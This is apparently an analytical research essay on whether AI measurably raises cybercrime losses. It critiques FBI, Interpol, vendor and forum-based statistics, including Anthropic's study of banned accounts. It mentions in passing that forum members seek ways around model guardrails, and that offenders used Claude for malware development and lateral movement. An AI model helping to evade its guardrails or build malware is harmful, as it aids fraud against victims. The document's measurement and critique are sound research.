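Lukosiute and colleagues conclude from this uncertainty that cost totals cannot reveal AI uplift, and propose that a panel of experts weigh other indicators instead. But their interval mostly describes uncertainty about the level of losses, and an error in the level need not hide a change. Let L be true losses in a year, r the share that reaches the records, and R recorded losses:

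R = r × L

If the share of losses that is recorded, r, stays constant, a 20% rise in true losses appears as a 20% rise in recorded losses, so an error in our estimate of r doesn't affect measured growth. But if r rises from 10% to 12%, recorded losses also grow by 20% with no additional crime, which looks the same in the data as a real increase.

The FBI's figures are the obvious series to test. CyberScoop reports losses of $4.2 billion for 2020, the FBI's annual reports give $6.9 billion for 2021 and $10.3 billion for 2022, and Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives $20.877 billion for 2025. CyberScoop puts the total for the six years to 2025 at more than $71.3 billion. These totals include every complaint, whether or not AI was involved, though the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) has a separate section on crimes that involved AI.

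| Year | Reported losses | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, before offenders could have made much use of ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2025, losses grew by an average of 27% a year. If AI had added 20% to losses by 2025, growth without it would have averaged 19% a year. That gap of eight percentage points is smaller than the difference in growth rates between 2023 and 2024, and far smaller than the drop in the growth rate from 2021 to 2023.

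The expected trend also depends on which years are used to estimate growth. ASIS International puts reported losses in 2015 at about $1 billion. Extending the average growth of 2015–2020 gives about $17.6 billion for 2025, and actual losses were roughly a fifth higher than that. Extending the growth of 2015–2022 gives about $28 billion, and actual losses were about a quarter lower. An analyst could use the same series to argue that AI had added a fifth to cybercrime or that growth had slowed since AI arrived.

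The source of the growth also changed from year to year. In 2024, complaints fell by about 2% while the average loss per complaint rose by 36%. The next year, complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is a 17% increase, while the average loss rose by only 7%. The jump in complaints could reflect more victims or a greater willingness to report, and the FBI's totals cannot separate the two.

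### Whether reporting and definitions have been stable

The FBI's totals come without yearly US reporting rates, but the mix of crimes has clearly changed. The six crime types in the survey by Breen and colleagues fell from 30% of complaints in 2019 to 14% in 2024. Such a shift can change the overall reporting rate even if the rate for each crime stays the same. Suppose people report 20% of the money they lose to investment scams and 5% of other losses. If investment scams grow from 20% to 40% of all losses while total losses stay the same, recorded losses rise by 38%.

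Multiplying the FBI's figures by a constant does not help with this. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, over seven times the FBI total. The federation built its estimate on the FBI's data and found the same 25.8% rise as the FBI's own series. Its estimate may be closer to the true level of losses, but it adds no evidence about the trend.

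Repeated surveys with unchanged questions would be a real check. The US academic and government surveys that Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed all cover years before ChatGPT. The latest is the Justice Department's survey of identity theft, which found losses of $16.4 billion in 2021. That is more than twice the losses from all online crimes reported to the FBI that year, even though the survey covers one type of crime, some of it offline. Australia has newer data from a 2024 survey by Voce and Morgan of the Australian Institute of Criminology, but its figure for average losses after recoveries is based on 40 people. The sample may also be partly self-selected, and the questions seem to mix losses at home with losses at work.

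Britain has the most useful recent survey series. DSIT interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, and 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. The figure was also 43% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1% over the latest year. DSIT changed the wording of its main question for the 2023/2024 survey, so earlier results are not comparable. Interviews for that survey began in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT was released, so the comparable series has no year from before generative AI.

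Better detection could also change what firms report. Some firms told DSIT's interviewers that phishing had become easier for attackers and that they were seeing more of it, but the share of businesses reporting any phishing fell from 42% to 38% in two years. DSIT could not tell whether the perceived increase came from more attacks or from better monitoring software.

The conclusion of Lukosiute and colleagues is too broad if people extend it from money to the number of victims. The British survey could detect a 20% rise in the share of businesses attacked, although not its cause. Such a rise would take the share from 43% to about 52%. With more than 2,000 firms, the margin of error is around two percentage points before weighting, and DSIT could already confirm the earlier fall of seven points as statistically significant. The survey would miss a rise in attacks on firms that already count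 as victims, and 29% of affected firms are attacked at least weekly. It would also have difficulty detecting a rise in the rarer crimes that do the most damage. About 3% of businesses suffered a cybercrime other than phishing, and a 20% increase would bring that to 3.6%, a change smaller than the survey's margin of error.

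## Counting crimes in which AI was used

Loss totals cannot show what caused a rise, so many organisations instead count the crimes in which offenders used AI. Published shares range from 2% of cybercrime complaints in the United States to 84% of ransomware attacks worldwide. Much of that range comes from differences in who decides whether AI was used, what rule they follow, and which crimes they include in the total.

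### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI labelled 22,364 of its 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 (2.2%) "AI Related". Those complaints reported losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. According to the trade publication PPC Land, 2025 was the first year the FBI tracked AI separately, and FBI analysts apply the label only when the person complaining mentions AI. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* also describes the labelled complaints as containing references to AI.

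This rule misses cases in which the victim doesn't notice that a voice was cloned, and it may count a complaint about a fake "AI trading bot" even if the scammers used no AI.

The share of crimes in which AI was used varies a lot by type. One of the types below is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

| Crime type | AI-labelled losses | All reported losses | Share |
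|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.6% |
| Romance scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1.4% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech support scams | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |

AI is easy to notice in the two types of crime at the top of the table. Investment scammers use fake videos of celebrities, and fake job applicants appear in video interviews where their lips don't match their speech. An email that a chatbot wrote in the name of a chief executive just looks like a well-written email. The ranking may therefore reflect how visible AI is in each type of crime more than how much offenders use it.

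The FBI compares the $632 million with the $8.6 billion and concludes, in a passage that PPC Land quotes, "that many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may well be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers had used no AI.

AI-labelled complaints also involve larger losses, averaging about $40,000 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of this difference comes from the mix of crimes, because investment fraud makes up 19% of AI-labelled complaints and only 7% of the rest. Average losses are 24% higher with the label than without it among investment complaints, and 11% higher among all other complaints. These smaller gaps may also have little to do with AI, since people who lose more have more reason to work out how the scam was done and describe it in detail.

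People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Scammers may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to recognise it.

### Police records in Africa

Interpol's figure is far higher, at 55% of all reported digital crime in Africa. *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026) takes this figure from Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, which draws on data from 36 member countries. Muncaster doesn't explain how crimes were classified as AI-driven, and the countries may well have used different criteria. For example, a police force that counted every fluent scam message as AI-driven would report a high share.

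Interpol also describes the ransomware groups Qilin and Akira as examples of AI-driven ransomware. If some countries count every attack by such a group as AI-driven, their figures partly measure how active the group is.

The denominator covers only crimes that reached the authorities in Africa. Reported losses there were $484 million in 2025, about half the losses that the FBI labelled AI-related in the United States. Many crimes committed from Africa would also appear in other countries' records, because Interpol says victims of scams and business email compromise are most likely to be in Europe and North America.

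Losses in the African data rose from $192 million in 2024, and Interpol says AI helped to drive the increase. If AI-driven crimes made up 55% of losses, as they did of cases, they would account for $266 million. The remaining $218 million would still be more than all the losses of 2024. Losses from crimes without AI would therefore also have risen, even if no crime in 2024 had involved AI.

### Ransomware victims' own judgements

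The 84% figure became widely known in October 2026 through CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. It comes from the yearly *Ransomware Risk Report* by Semperis, which sells security software. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026). Whether an attack was counted as linked to AI therefore depended on what the victims' own staff believed.

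Semperis presents the number as a share of attacks, while the text of the CBS News story presents it as a share of victims. The two can differ widely, because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks in the past year. Suppose every victim suffered two attacks, and offenders used AI in a random 60% of attacks. The chance that neither attack on a victim used AI would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so 84% of victims would have suffered at least one attack that used AI. If every victim suffered three attacks, offenders would need to use AI in only 46% of them to reach the same 84% of victims.

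Semperis counts attacks that "weaponized AI in some way", which could cover many kinds of attack. It also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These two numbers add up to exactly 84%. That may be a coincidence, or Semperis may have combined two answers that did not overlap. If it did, slightly over half of the 84% would be attacks on the victim's AI systems, and the share of victims whose attackers used AI tools of their own would be closer to 40%.

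Most respondents probably could not know whether the offender used AI. Staff who clean up after an attack find encrypted files, system logs and a ransom note, but they rarely have evidence of how the offender wrote a phishing email or a piece of malware.

A second vendor's survey comes closer to asking about uplift. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims said that AI had made the attack more effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* lists more convincing phishing emails, impersonation and theft of login details as the supposed ways AI helped. Nobody can observe how the same attack would have gone without AI, which a victim would need to know to answer the question well.

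### The withdrawn 80% figure

In April 2025, a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management published a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware events (80.83%) to offenders who used AI. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security company.

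Siegel and colleagues labelled eight ransomware groups as AI users and counted every attack listed for them, which gave 2,272 events, including 815 by LockBit. But affiliates carry out the attacks, so one affiliate's use of a chatbot is little evidence that the others used one. The evidence that the groups used AI was also thin. Of the eight sources cited next to the groups' names, only those for Akira and FunkSec mention AI in their titles, and the one for Akira is a prediction about 2025.

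The 80.83% appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by only ten groups, with every other group left out. A later table in the paper lists yearly attacks for ten "AI associated" groups, made up of the same eight plus Play, with 340 attacks in 2024, and Medusa, with 199. The ten groups' attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, which the paper gives as the total for all recorded ransomware. If all ten groups used AI, as the later table implies, the share would be 100%.

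FBI data give a rough idea of how much this matters. Ten of the most frequently reported ransomware variants accounted for 57% of the ransomware incidents reported to the FBI in 2025. If the paper's ten groups had a similar share in 2024, and all eight groups labeled as AI users did use AI, those eight would have carried out only about 46% of all attacks.

Critics focused on the lack of evidence. In TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, says that not all of them use AI. He also objects that the paper treats Emotet, which he says disappeared years ago, as AI-driven. The paper also lists WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was being updated. Siegel replied that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that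 "we should find a way to measure it".

### Detecting machine-written email

Email allows a more objective test because researchers can examine what offenders wrote without relying on victims to notice that AI was used. Most detection software either uses a classifier or measures how predictable the text is. A classifier learns differences in vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure from large numbers of emails written by people and by language models. Predictability is useful because a language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so text in which almost every word is a likely choice probably came from a machine.

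Neither approach is reliable for a single short email, because some people write in a formal, predictable style and an offender can edit a chatbot's draft. With thousands of emails, though, researchers can estimate how often the detector flags an email by mistake. Hardly any spammers used language models before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly every earlier email that the detector flags is a false positive.

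Researchers at Columbia University and the email security company Barracuda used this check in a 2025 study of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda had caught since February 2022. They estimated that by April 2025, 51% of the spam but only 14% of the business email compromise messages were machine-written. The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but were no more urgent in tone.

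This is much better evidence than a survey of victims, but it measures only how emails were written. Some spam is legal advertising, and a few bulk senders who switch to a chatbot can greatly raise the share of emails written with AI. The data exclude emails that got past Barracuda's filters. Spammers may also have sent the same number of messages as before and just replaced an old template with a chatbot's text.

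The result suggests that the FBI's label misses much of the AI use in these crimes. Only 1% of losses from business email compromise carry that label, while 14% of such emails in Barracuda's data were machine-written. These figures need not match, because the first is a share of money and the second a share of messages, but one would expect a large gap if victims rarely recognise machine-written email.

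### Correcting for labelling errors

If researchers know how often a detector makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the share it reports. Let m be the true share of machine-written emails, s the fraction of those that the detector catches, and f the fraction of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. The share it flags, p, is then:

p = s × m + f × (1 − m)

Solving for the true share gives:

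m = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

| Flagged (p) | Machine-written emails caught (s) | Human-written emails flagged (f) | True share (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 5% | 47% |
| 40% | 60% | 5% | 64% |
| 6% | 80% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 6% | 80% | 6% | 0% |

In the first row, machines wrote 467 of every 1,000 emails. The detector catches 373 of these and wrongly flags 27 of the other 533, so it flags 400 in total. If offenders edit their drafts and the detector catches only 60% of machine-written emails, the same 400 flags would mean that machines wrote 64% of all the emails.

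False positives matter most when machine-written email is rare. In the third row, the detector flags 60 emails in 1,000, and people wrote 49 of them. If the false positive rate were one percentage point higher, the same 60 flags would mean there was no machine-written email.

A detector's false positive and false negative rates can both change. Emails from before ChatGPT give the false positive rate for 2022, but people have since picked up phrases from chatbots and begun using AI to correct their writing. To measure the false negative rate, researchers usually have to generate test emails themselves, and these may be easier to detect than the ones offenders send.

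The same correction applies to complaints. If victims recognise AI in one case out of ten and never report it when it wasn't used, the FBI's 2.2% implies a true share of 22%. If they recognise it in one case out of 25, the true share is 55%, the same as Interpol's figure for Africa. But if they recognise it in one case out of ten and also mention AI in 1% of complaints about crimes that didn't involve it, the true share falls to 14%. Investigators could estimate these rates by comparing victims' reports with the chat logs on devices seized from offenders.

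### What AI companies see in their own records

AI companies have records of what people typed into their models, so they can check whether an offender used them. The most detailed study based on such records, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. The researchers chose the 832 from a larger number of banned accounts because their records were detailed enough to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

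Most of the offenders wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). The median account used it for 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the offender's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model and its interface could help with the request, and up to 30 on actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

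Better detection may explain some of this increase, as the researchers acknowledge, and could in principle explain all of it. Even with no change in the true mix of offenders, the share would have risen from 33% to 56% if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to other accounts. The company has since changed its detection systems to find more of the riskiest accounts, so a future sample would probably contain more of them even if offenders behaved as before.

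The score doesn't measure uplift either, because it includes the offender's own skill and intent and doesn't compare the result with what the same person could have done using older tools. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled offenders used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The small gap could mean that AI lets novices attempt things they couldn't do before, but ready-made kits could also explain it, since they bundle many techniques.

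The sample also misses a lot:

- Offenders who used other companies' models, or ran an open model on their own computers, do not appear in it. Nor do those who avoided detection.

- The accounts broke Anthropic's rules on cyber activity, so the study says little about romance or investment scams. The FBI attributes 85% of reported losses in 2025 to cyber-enabled fraud.

- The study includes at least one espionage operation, and its results don't separate offenders who wanted money from those who didn't.

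- The records show what people asked for and what the model did, but usually not whether a victim lost money.

### From a share to an estimate of uplift

A count of AI-involved crimes can measure how quickly offenders adopt AI if the labelling rule and the error rates stay the same. Email detection comes closest to meeting this condition because researchers can test a detector on old messages. The FBI's label covers only one year so far. If the share of crimes with this label rises in 2026, offenders may be using more AI, or victims may have become better at noticing it.

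Adoption figures are also useful in other research designs. Researchers who compare trends between crimes need to know which ones AI has affected most. Risk models such as those by Murray and colleagues assume that every offender uses AI, and need a realistic rate of use instead. Both designs need separate figures for different crimes and stages. For example, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found far more uptake of AI on the darknet forum Dread in communities that share knowledge than in those concerned with carrying out fraud.

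To get from adoption to uplift, a researcher also needs to know how much AI increases each user's output. Let a be the share of crimes that involve AI and g the proportional increase in the number of crimes a user commits. If AI brings in no new offenders and its users take no victims from rivals:

uplift = (a × g) ÷ (1 + g × (1 − a))

Suppose an experiment finds that AI lets offenders commit 40% more crimes. With the FBI's share of 2.2%, the uplift would be 0.6%. With Interpol's 55% it would be 19%, and with Semperis's 84% it would be 32%. The three shares describe different crimes in different places, so they are not competing estimates of one quantity, but they show how strongly the result depends on how crimes are labelled. The gain per user matters just as much. If AI doubled users' output, the uplift with a 55% share would be 38% instead of 19%.

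## Studying offenders through underground forums

Complaints and AI companies' records can show that an offender used AI, but seldom whether it helped. Offenders discuss that on underground forums, which are websites where they ask for advice, trade tools and complain about what doesn't work. The posts are dated and go back to well before ChatGPT, so researchers can compare what people wrote before and after AI tools became available.

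Hughes and colleagues describe their procedure step by step, including a part that failed, so their study is a good guide to the method.

### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

The researchers started with CrimeBB, an archive of forum posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares with other academics under licence. It holds more than 100 million posts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Anyone can join the forums, which cover general hacking as well as narrower subjects such as stolen accounts, cheating in video games and romance scams.

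The researchers searched for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", to find discussions of AI. If any post matched, they included the whole thread, because a reply often makes little sense alone. The search found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They then dropped threads that started before November 2022, which left 97,895.

That step removed 88% of the matches. Some of the older threads may have been about earlier kinds of machine learning, but words like "model" and "prompt" have many other uses, so a raw count of keyword matches would be a very poor measure of interest in AI.

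Next, the researchers used a topic model, software that groups texts with similar meanings. It produced 122 topics, 11 of which they judged to be about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month. As a check, they looked at six boards that one forum had set aside for AI, and found that the software had not assigned 43.7% of the threads there to any topic. It is especially likely to miss new subjects, because a topic needs at least ten similar threads. The topic counts can show when discussion of a subject picked up, as with the rise in threads about coding assistants in 2025, but they understate how much discussion there was.

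Nobody could read all 97,895 threads closely, so the researchers drew three samples:

- 300 threads chosen at random, spread across forums and dates

- 300 threads spread across the topics

- 2,603 threads that an AI model had picked out as being about AI-assisted coding

Two researchers read these 3,203 threads and coded them, meaning they labelled what people were discussing and gradually grouped the labels into themes. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

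The AI model selected 81% of the coded threads. These were longer than typical threads and mostly about programming, since that was what the researchers had asked the model to find. Hughes and colleagues say that this sample alone would have been "wholly misleading". The other two samples contained uses of AI that the model's selection had missed altogether, though they were far more common on the forums.

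Small random samples tend to miss rare events. If a use of AI appears in none of 300 random threads, it could still appear in up to 1% of all threads (at the 95% confidence level), or nearly 1,000 of them. The extra reading would probably have revealed any common use, but it could easily have missed a few very successful offenders.

### A classifier that passed its test and then failed

The researchers picked the 2,603 threads using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that they ran on their own computers. The model assigned each thread it read to one of five categories, and it labelled 97.3% of all threads "other". Two of the categories come close to measuring uplift. The model put 106 threads in the "barrier" category, for people who said AI coding had helped them overcome a barrier, and 244 in the "changed" category, for people who said it had changed how they worked.

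The researchers read the threads the model had picked and found that about 80% were relevant, but the specific category was almost always wrong. They discarded the categories, so the 106 threads are not evidence that AI helped 106 people past a barrier.

They had tested the model beforehand by checking 100 threads by hand, and the results looked acceptable. But going by the final counts, the model would label fewer than three of a typical 100 threads as anything but "other", and most likely none as either of the two categories that matter most, so the test mainly showed that it could recognise irrelevant threads.

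A better test would sample perhaps 100 threads from each category, plus several hundred labelled "other" to see how many relevant threads the model had missed. A small error rate among the "other" threads matters because there are so many of them. If 1% were really about AI coding, the model would have found about 2,080 relevant threads and missed about 950, nearly a third of the total.

AI models can do better on simpler questions. In *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (2024), a model summarised more than 700 forum conversations and extracted specific facts from them. On average, 90% of what it identified was correct, and it found 88.2% of what it should have found. But deciding whether a tool has changed how someone works takes more judgement than identifying which software a thread is about. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat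 Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 reports about security threats and found the models inconsistent and overconfident. A model's answers to each new question therefore still need to be checked by hand, even if it scored well on an earlier one.

### Who benefited up to the end of 2025

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI was turning novices into capable offenders. Beginners who couldn't program often didn't know which part of the generated code had failed or how to ask for a correction. AI tools advertised specifically for crime attracted a lot of curiosity, but the researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them. Many newcomers wanted company as much as instruction and had little interest in learning from a chatbot.

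People who could already program found the tools more useful, mostly for routine work they had previously done by searching the web or copying old code. Many of their success stories came from legitimate jobs or hobby projects. The researchers found no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new software vulnerability.

Forum members often discussed how to get around guardrails. From late 2024, they complained that methods were hard to find and soon stopped working. These complaints are the main evidence for the researchers' view that guardrails hinder large-scale use by novices.

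The clearest practical use was in bulk schemes that make very little money per item. Members filled advertising-funded websites with generated articles, produced e-books, ran social media bots and automated parts of romance scams. Some of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still needed a lot of manual editing and account management.

We can infer less about uplift in cybercrime losses from this finding than it may seem. An e-book written by a chatbot may be worthless without defrauding anyone. The website owners were also losing income, which they blamed on people using chatbots and Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites. They responded by generating more pages. Someone in that position can use AI heavily and still earn less than before it existed.

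The forums revealed little about the use of voice cloning or fake video to defraud companies. Members mostly discussed news reports of such fraud, and the researchers suspect that more professional groups commit it elsewhere.

Changes in the amount of discussion are also hard to interpret. Threads about AI tools made for crime became less common after early 2024, which Hughes and colleagues connect with disappointment. Threads about automating articles also declined, but the researchers suggest that this was because the methods had begun to work well and people had less need to discuss them. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend on reading the posts, because a drop in the counts alone could mean either that people had abandoned a tool or that they had learned to use it.

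### What changed in 2026

An extension of the study to July 2026 covers 175,290 threads. From January, forum members began using Claude for programming on a large scale, about when the legitimate software industry did. They used it mostly for the general coding needed to run an illegal business, and much less for crime-specific code. They also discussed AI agents more often, mainly as a way to do dull administrative work and make bots behave like people.

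The extension overturned part of the original result. An earlier version of the paper said that AI-assisted coding might well become standard practice in cybercrime, and the revised version reports that this is happening. The University of Edinburgh's headline about AI failing to make inroads is therefore out of date on adoption.

The findings about who benefits changed less. Skilled users still got the most from the tools, while beginners posted many complaints. Members also complained more about struggling to maintain projects they had built quickly with AI. Adoption had risen sharply, but the complaints about finished projects that made no money did not suggest that income had risen to match.

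The data end in July 2026, two months before the start of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November. AI models have improved a great deal since the data end, so a finding that novices gained little may not hold for those using the latest models.

### Counting mentions of AI on Dread

Sundriyal and colleagues studied one forum, Dread, over a longer period. Dread is an English-language site on the anonymous Tor network, organised into communities like Reddit. The researchers started with its main fraud community, listed the 20 others that its members mentioned most, and kept those that were active and focused on fraud. This gave them nine communities with 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026.

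They grouped the communities by six stages of a fraud and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions, mostly product names. They found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI.

| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Mentions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 65,332 | 682 | 104 |
| Obtaining stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 9 |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 17 |
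| Forging identities | 16,645 | 30 | 18 |
| Carrying out bank fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 5 |
| Cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 4 |

Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI "saturates" the communities that build knowledge and leaves the operational ones largely untouched. Their data support only the weaker claim that one hacking community mentions AI more than the others do, and even there only about 1% of posts and comments mention it. The identity forgery community, which they class as operational, mentions AI slightly more often than the fraud techniques community and about twice as often as the stolen data community, both of which they class as knowledge-building.

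The eight mentions in the bank fraud and cash-out communities are still fewer than the 25 or so expected at the combined rate of the three other fraud stages. But the search may have missed some, because its terms didn't include plain "AI", so a money launderer who wrote "I used AI for this" would not have counted. People may also discuss the practical side of these crimes in private messages. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether AI is of little use at these stages, has yet to arrive, or doesn't come up in semi-public discussion. They expect the cash-out community to be the first to show substantial practical use, because its posts attract the most replies and its problems differ from case to case.

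#### How large was the rise?

The study's most quotable result is that monthly mentions of AI rose 20.3-fold after ChatGPT's release. There were 83 mentions in the 58 months before it and 1,019 afterwards. The researchers divide the later mentions by 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months. With 38, the rise is 18.7-fold:

(1,019 ÷ 38) ÷ (83 ÷ 58) = 18.7

A more serious problem is that the counts of AI mentions aren't adjusted for how busy the forum was. If members wrote twice as much per month after ChatGPT's release as before, mentions of AI would have doubled even if their interest in AI had not changed.

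The paper's figures limit how large this problem could be. Total activity never exceeded about 7,500 posts and comments a month. If every month after ChatGPT's release had been that busy, the later period would contain 285,000 posts and comments, leaving about 88,000 for the earlier one. The share mentioning AI would still have risen 3.8-fold.

| Calculation | Rise in AI mentions |
|---|---|
| As published, with 35 months | 20.3-fold |
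| With 38 months | 18.7-fold |
| With 38 months, if monthly activity doubled | 9.4-fold |
| With 38 months, if every later month matched the busiest | 3.8-fold |

The last row is an extreme case, so the true rise was probably well above fourfold. Part of the rise was inevitable, because 375 of the matches are for ChatGPT, which nobody could have mentioned before it existed. Other names on the list are ambiguous. Gemini, for example, is also a cryptocurrency exchange, which fraudsters have reason to discuss. The researchers narrowed some ambiguous terms and inspected samples of the matches, but did not report an error rate.

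Interest in AI clearly grew on Dread, but mentions of AI don't show how many members used it for fraud, since a mention could be a question, a joke or a complaint.

### Do successful offenders keep quiet?

Any study of open forums may miss the offenders who matter most. Skilled people may use private groups, and anyone with a profitable method has a reason to hide it from competitors and the police. This silence could badly distort the evidence. Suppose 30% of AI users gain a lot and the rest are disappointed, but those who gain are only a fifth as likely to post about their results. Only 8% of the accounts on the forum would then be success stories.

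Hughes and colleagues accept that their data miss closed groups and people who communicate only in private, but they argue that real gains would still leave traces. Forum members earn money and status by selling methods, and AI is a fashionable selling point, so if a method reliably helped people commit crimes, tutorials, tools and paid services should soon appear. The researchers found many guides to the bulk schemes where AI does help, but hardly any to the more technical crimes.

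Studying more exclusive forums is one way to test the objection. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, examined 163 conversations on 21 forums from January to July 2025. The forums included XSS, Exploit and RAMP, which admit members by invitation or after vetting. XSS and Exploit supplied 73 of the conversations. The researchers rated the technical level of 32% of the 163 conversations as high.

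The findings were much the same as on the open forums. Dupont and colleagues judged that AI use was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", and that members had more promising ideas for scams than for malware. Experienced members complained about unreliable code, and some worried that AI companies would pass their conversations to the police. Low skill alone therefore does not explain the scepticism on open forums.

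This answers only part of the objection. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members also withhold their best knowledge, and that some posts come from security analysts posing as criminals. Their data end before AI-assisted coding spread in 2026. They chose the conversations they studied from 12,707 returned by an AI search tool, so they may have missed relevant ones.

Leaks can show what organised groups do in private. In May 2026, someone published internal chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group that accounts for about 10% of the year's known victims worldwide, according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026). Check Point Research reports that the group's administrator acknowledged the leak. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) analysed 3,366 messages and found evidence of AI-assisted operations. KELA describes AI-assisted coding, and Vectra AI found members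 using chatbots to write messages to victims during ransom negotiations. Lawfare reports that another extortion group, FulcrumSec, claimed to have used ChatGPT to summarise a victim's stolen data.

Forum posts show almost none of this. They also don't show the daily use of ChatGPT that scam workers described to Gressel and colleagues, or the sophisticated tools that Biasini found in skilled users' prompt logs.

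The reply by Hughes and colleagues is therefore convincing for novices, who would be the customers for any tutorial or easy tool and who ask their questions in public, but much weaker for organised groups. A ransomware gang that negotiates faster keeps the extra money without selling its method, and a scam company can train its own staff. The researchers' own reading of the article-automation threads also suggests that people may talk less about a method once it works.

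But the leaks don't establish large gains either. Writing messages, summarising files and fixing code are routine tasks that people also describe on the forums. The Gentlemen might have attacked as many companies without AI, and the chats can't show how much money the group would have made without it.

### What forum posts can measure

Forums are most useful for establishing when offenders adopted a tool. They showed Claude spreading in early 2026, so a researcher comparing crime trends before and after AI tools arrived could use that date instead of assuming that every effect began with ChatGPT. Forums also reveal obstacles, because people who are stuck ask for help. An experiment that gives novices a working AI tool and a well-defined task may remove the difficulties that beginners complain about, such as choosing a target or getting paid.

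Researchers could estimate adoption better if they counted people as well as posts. On Dread, 8.8% of accounts wrote 48.4% of the content, so a few enthusiasts could produce a large share of the AI mentions. Pseudonyms often last for years, so researchers could follow accounts from before AI tools were available to see whether their owners take on harder projects or sell more. However, one person can use several accounts, and the growing number of posts written by chatbots makes people harder to count and follow.

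Forum posts can't show how much AI adds to losses because they don't record how many people a member defrauded, what the victims lost, or what the member would have earned with older tools. Members' estimates of their gains from AI are unreliable too. Hughes and colleagues cite an early-2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it.

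Forum findings up to July 2026 give good reason to doubt any risk model in which AI quickly turns large numbers of novices into successful hackers. But they give much less reason to assume that AI has little effect on ransomware gangs or scam companies, because their work rarely appears on the forums.

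## Reading prices, wages and payments in criminal markets

Purchases are better evidence of what a tool is worth to its user than forum posts, which rarely show it. A buyer who pays $3,000 for face-swapping software presumably expects to earn more than that with it. Offenders also buy much of what they need from each other, so if AI now does work they used to pay for, the people who sell that work should be charging less, losing customers or employing fewer people.

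A chatbot can replace a translator, but if it also brings in more victims, it creates more work for money launderers. Economists call the translator's service a substitute for AI and the launderer's a complement.

### What should change if AI does the work

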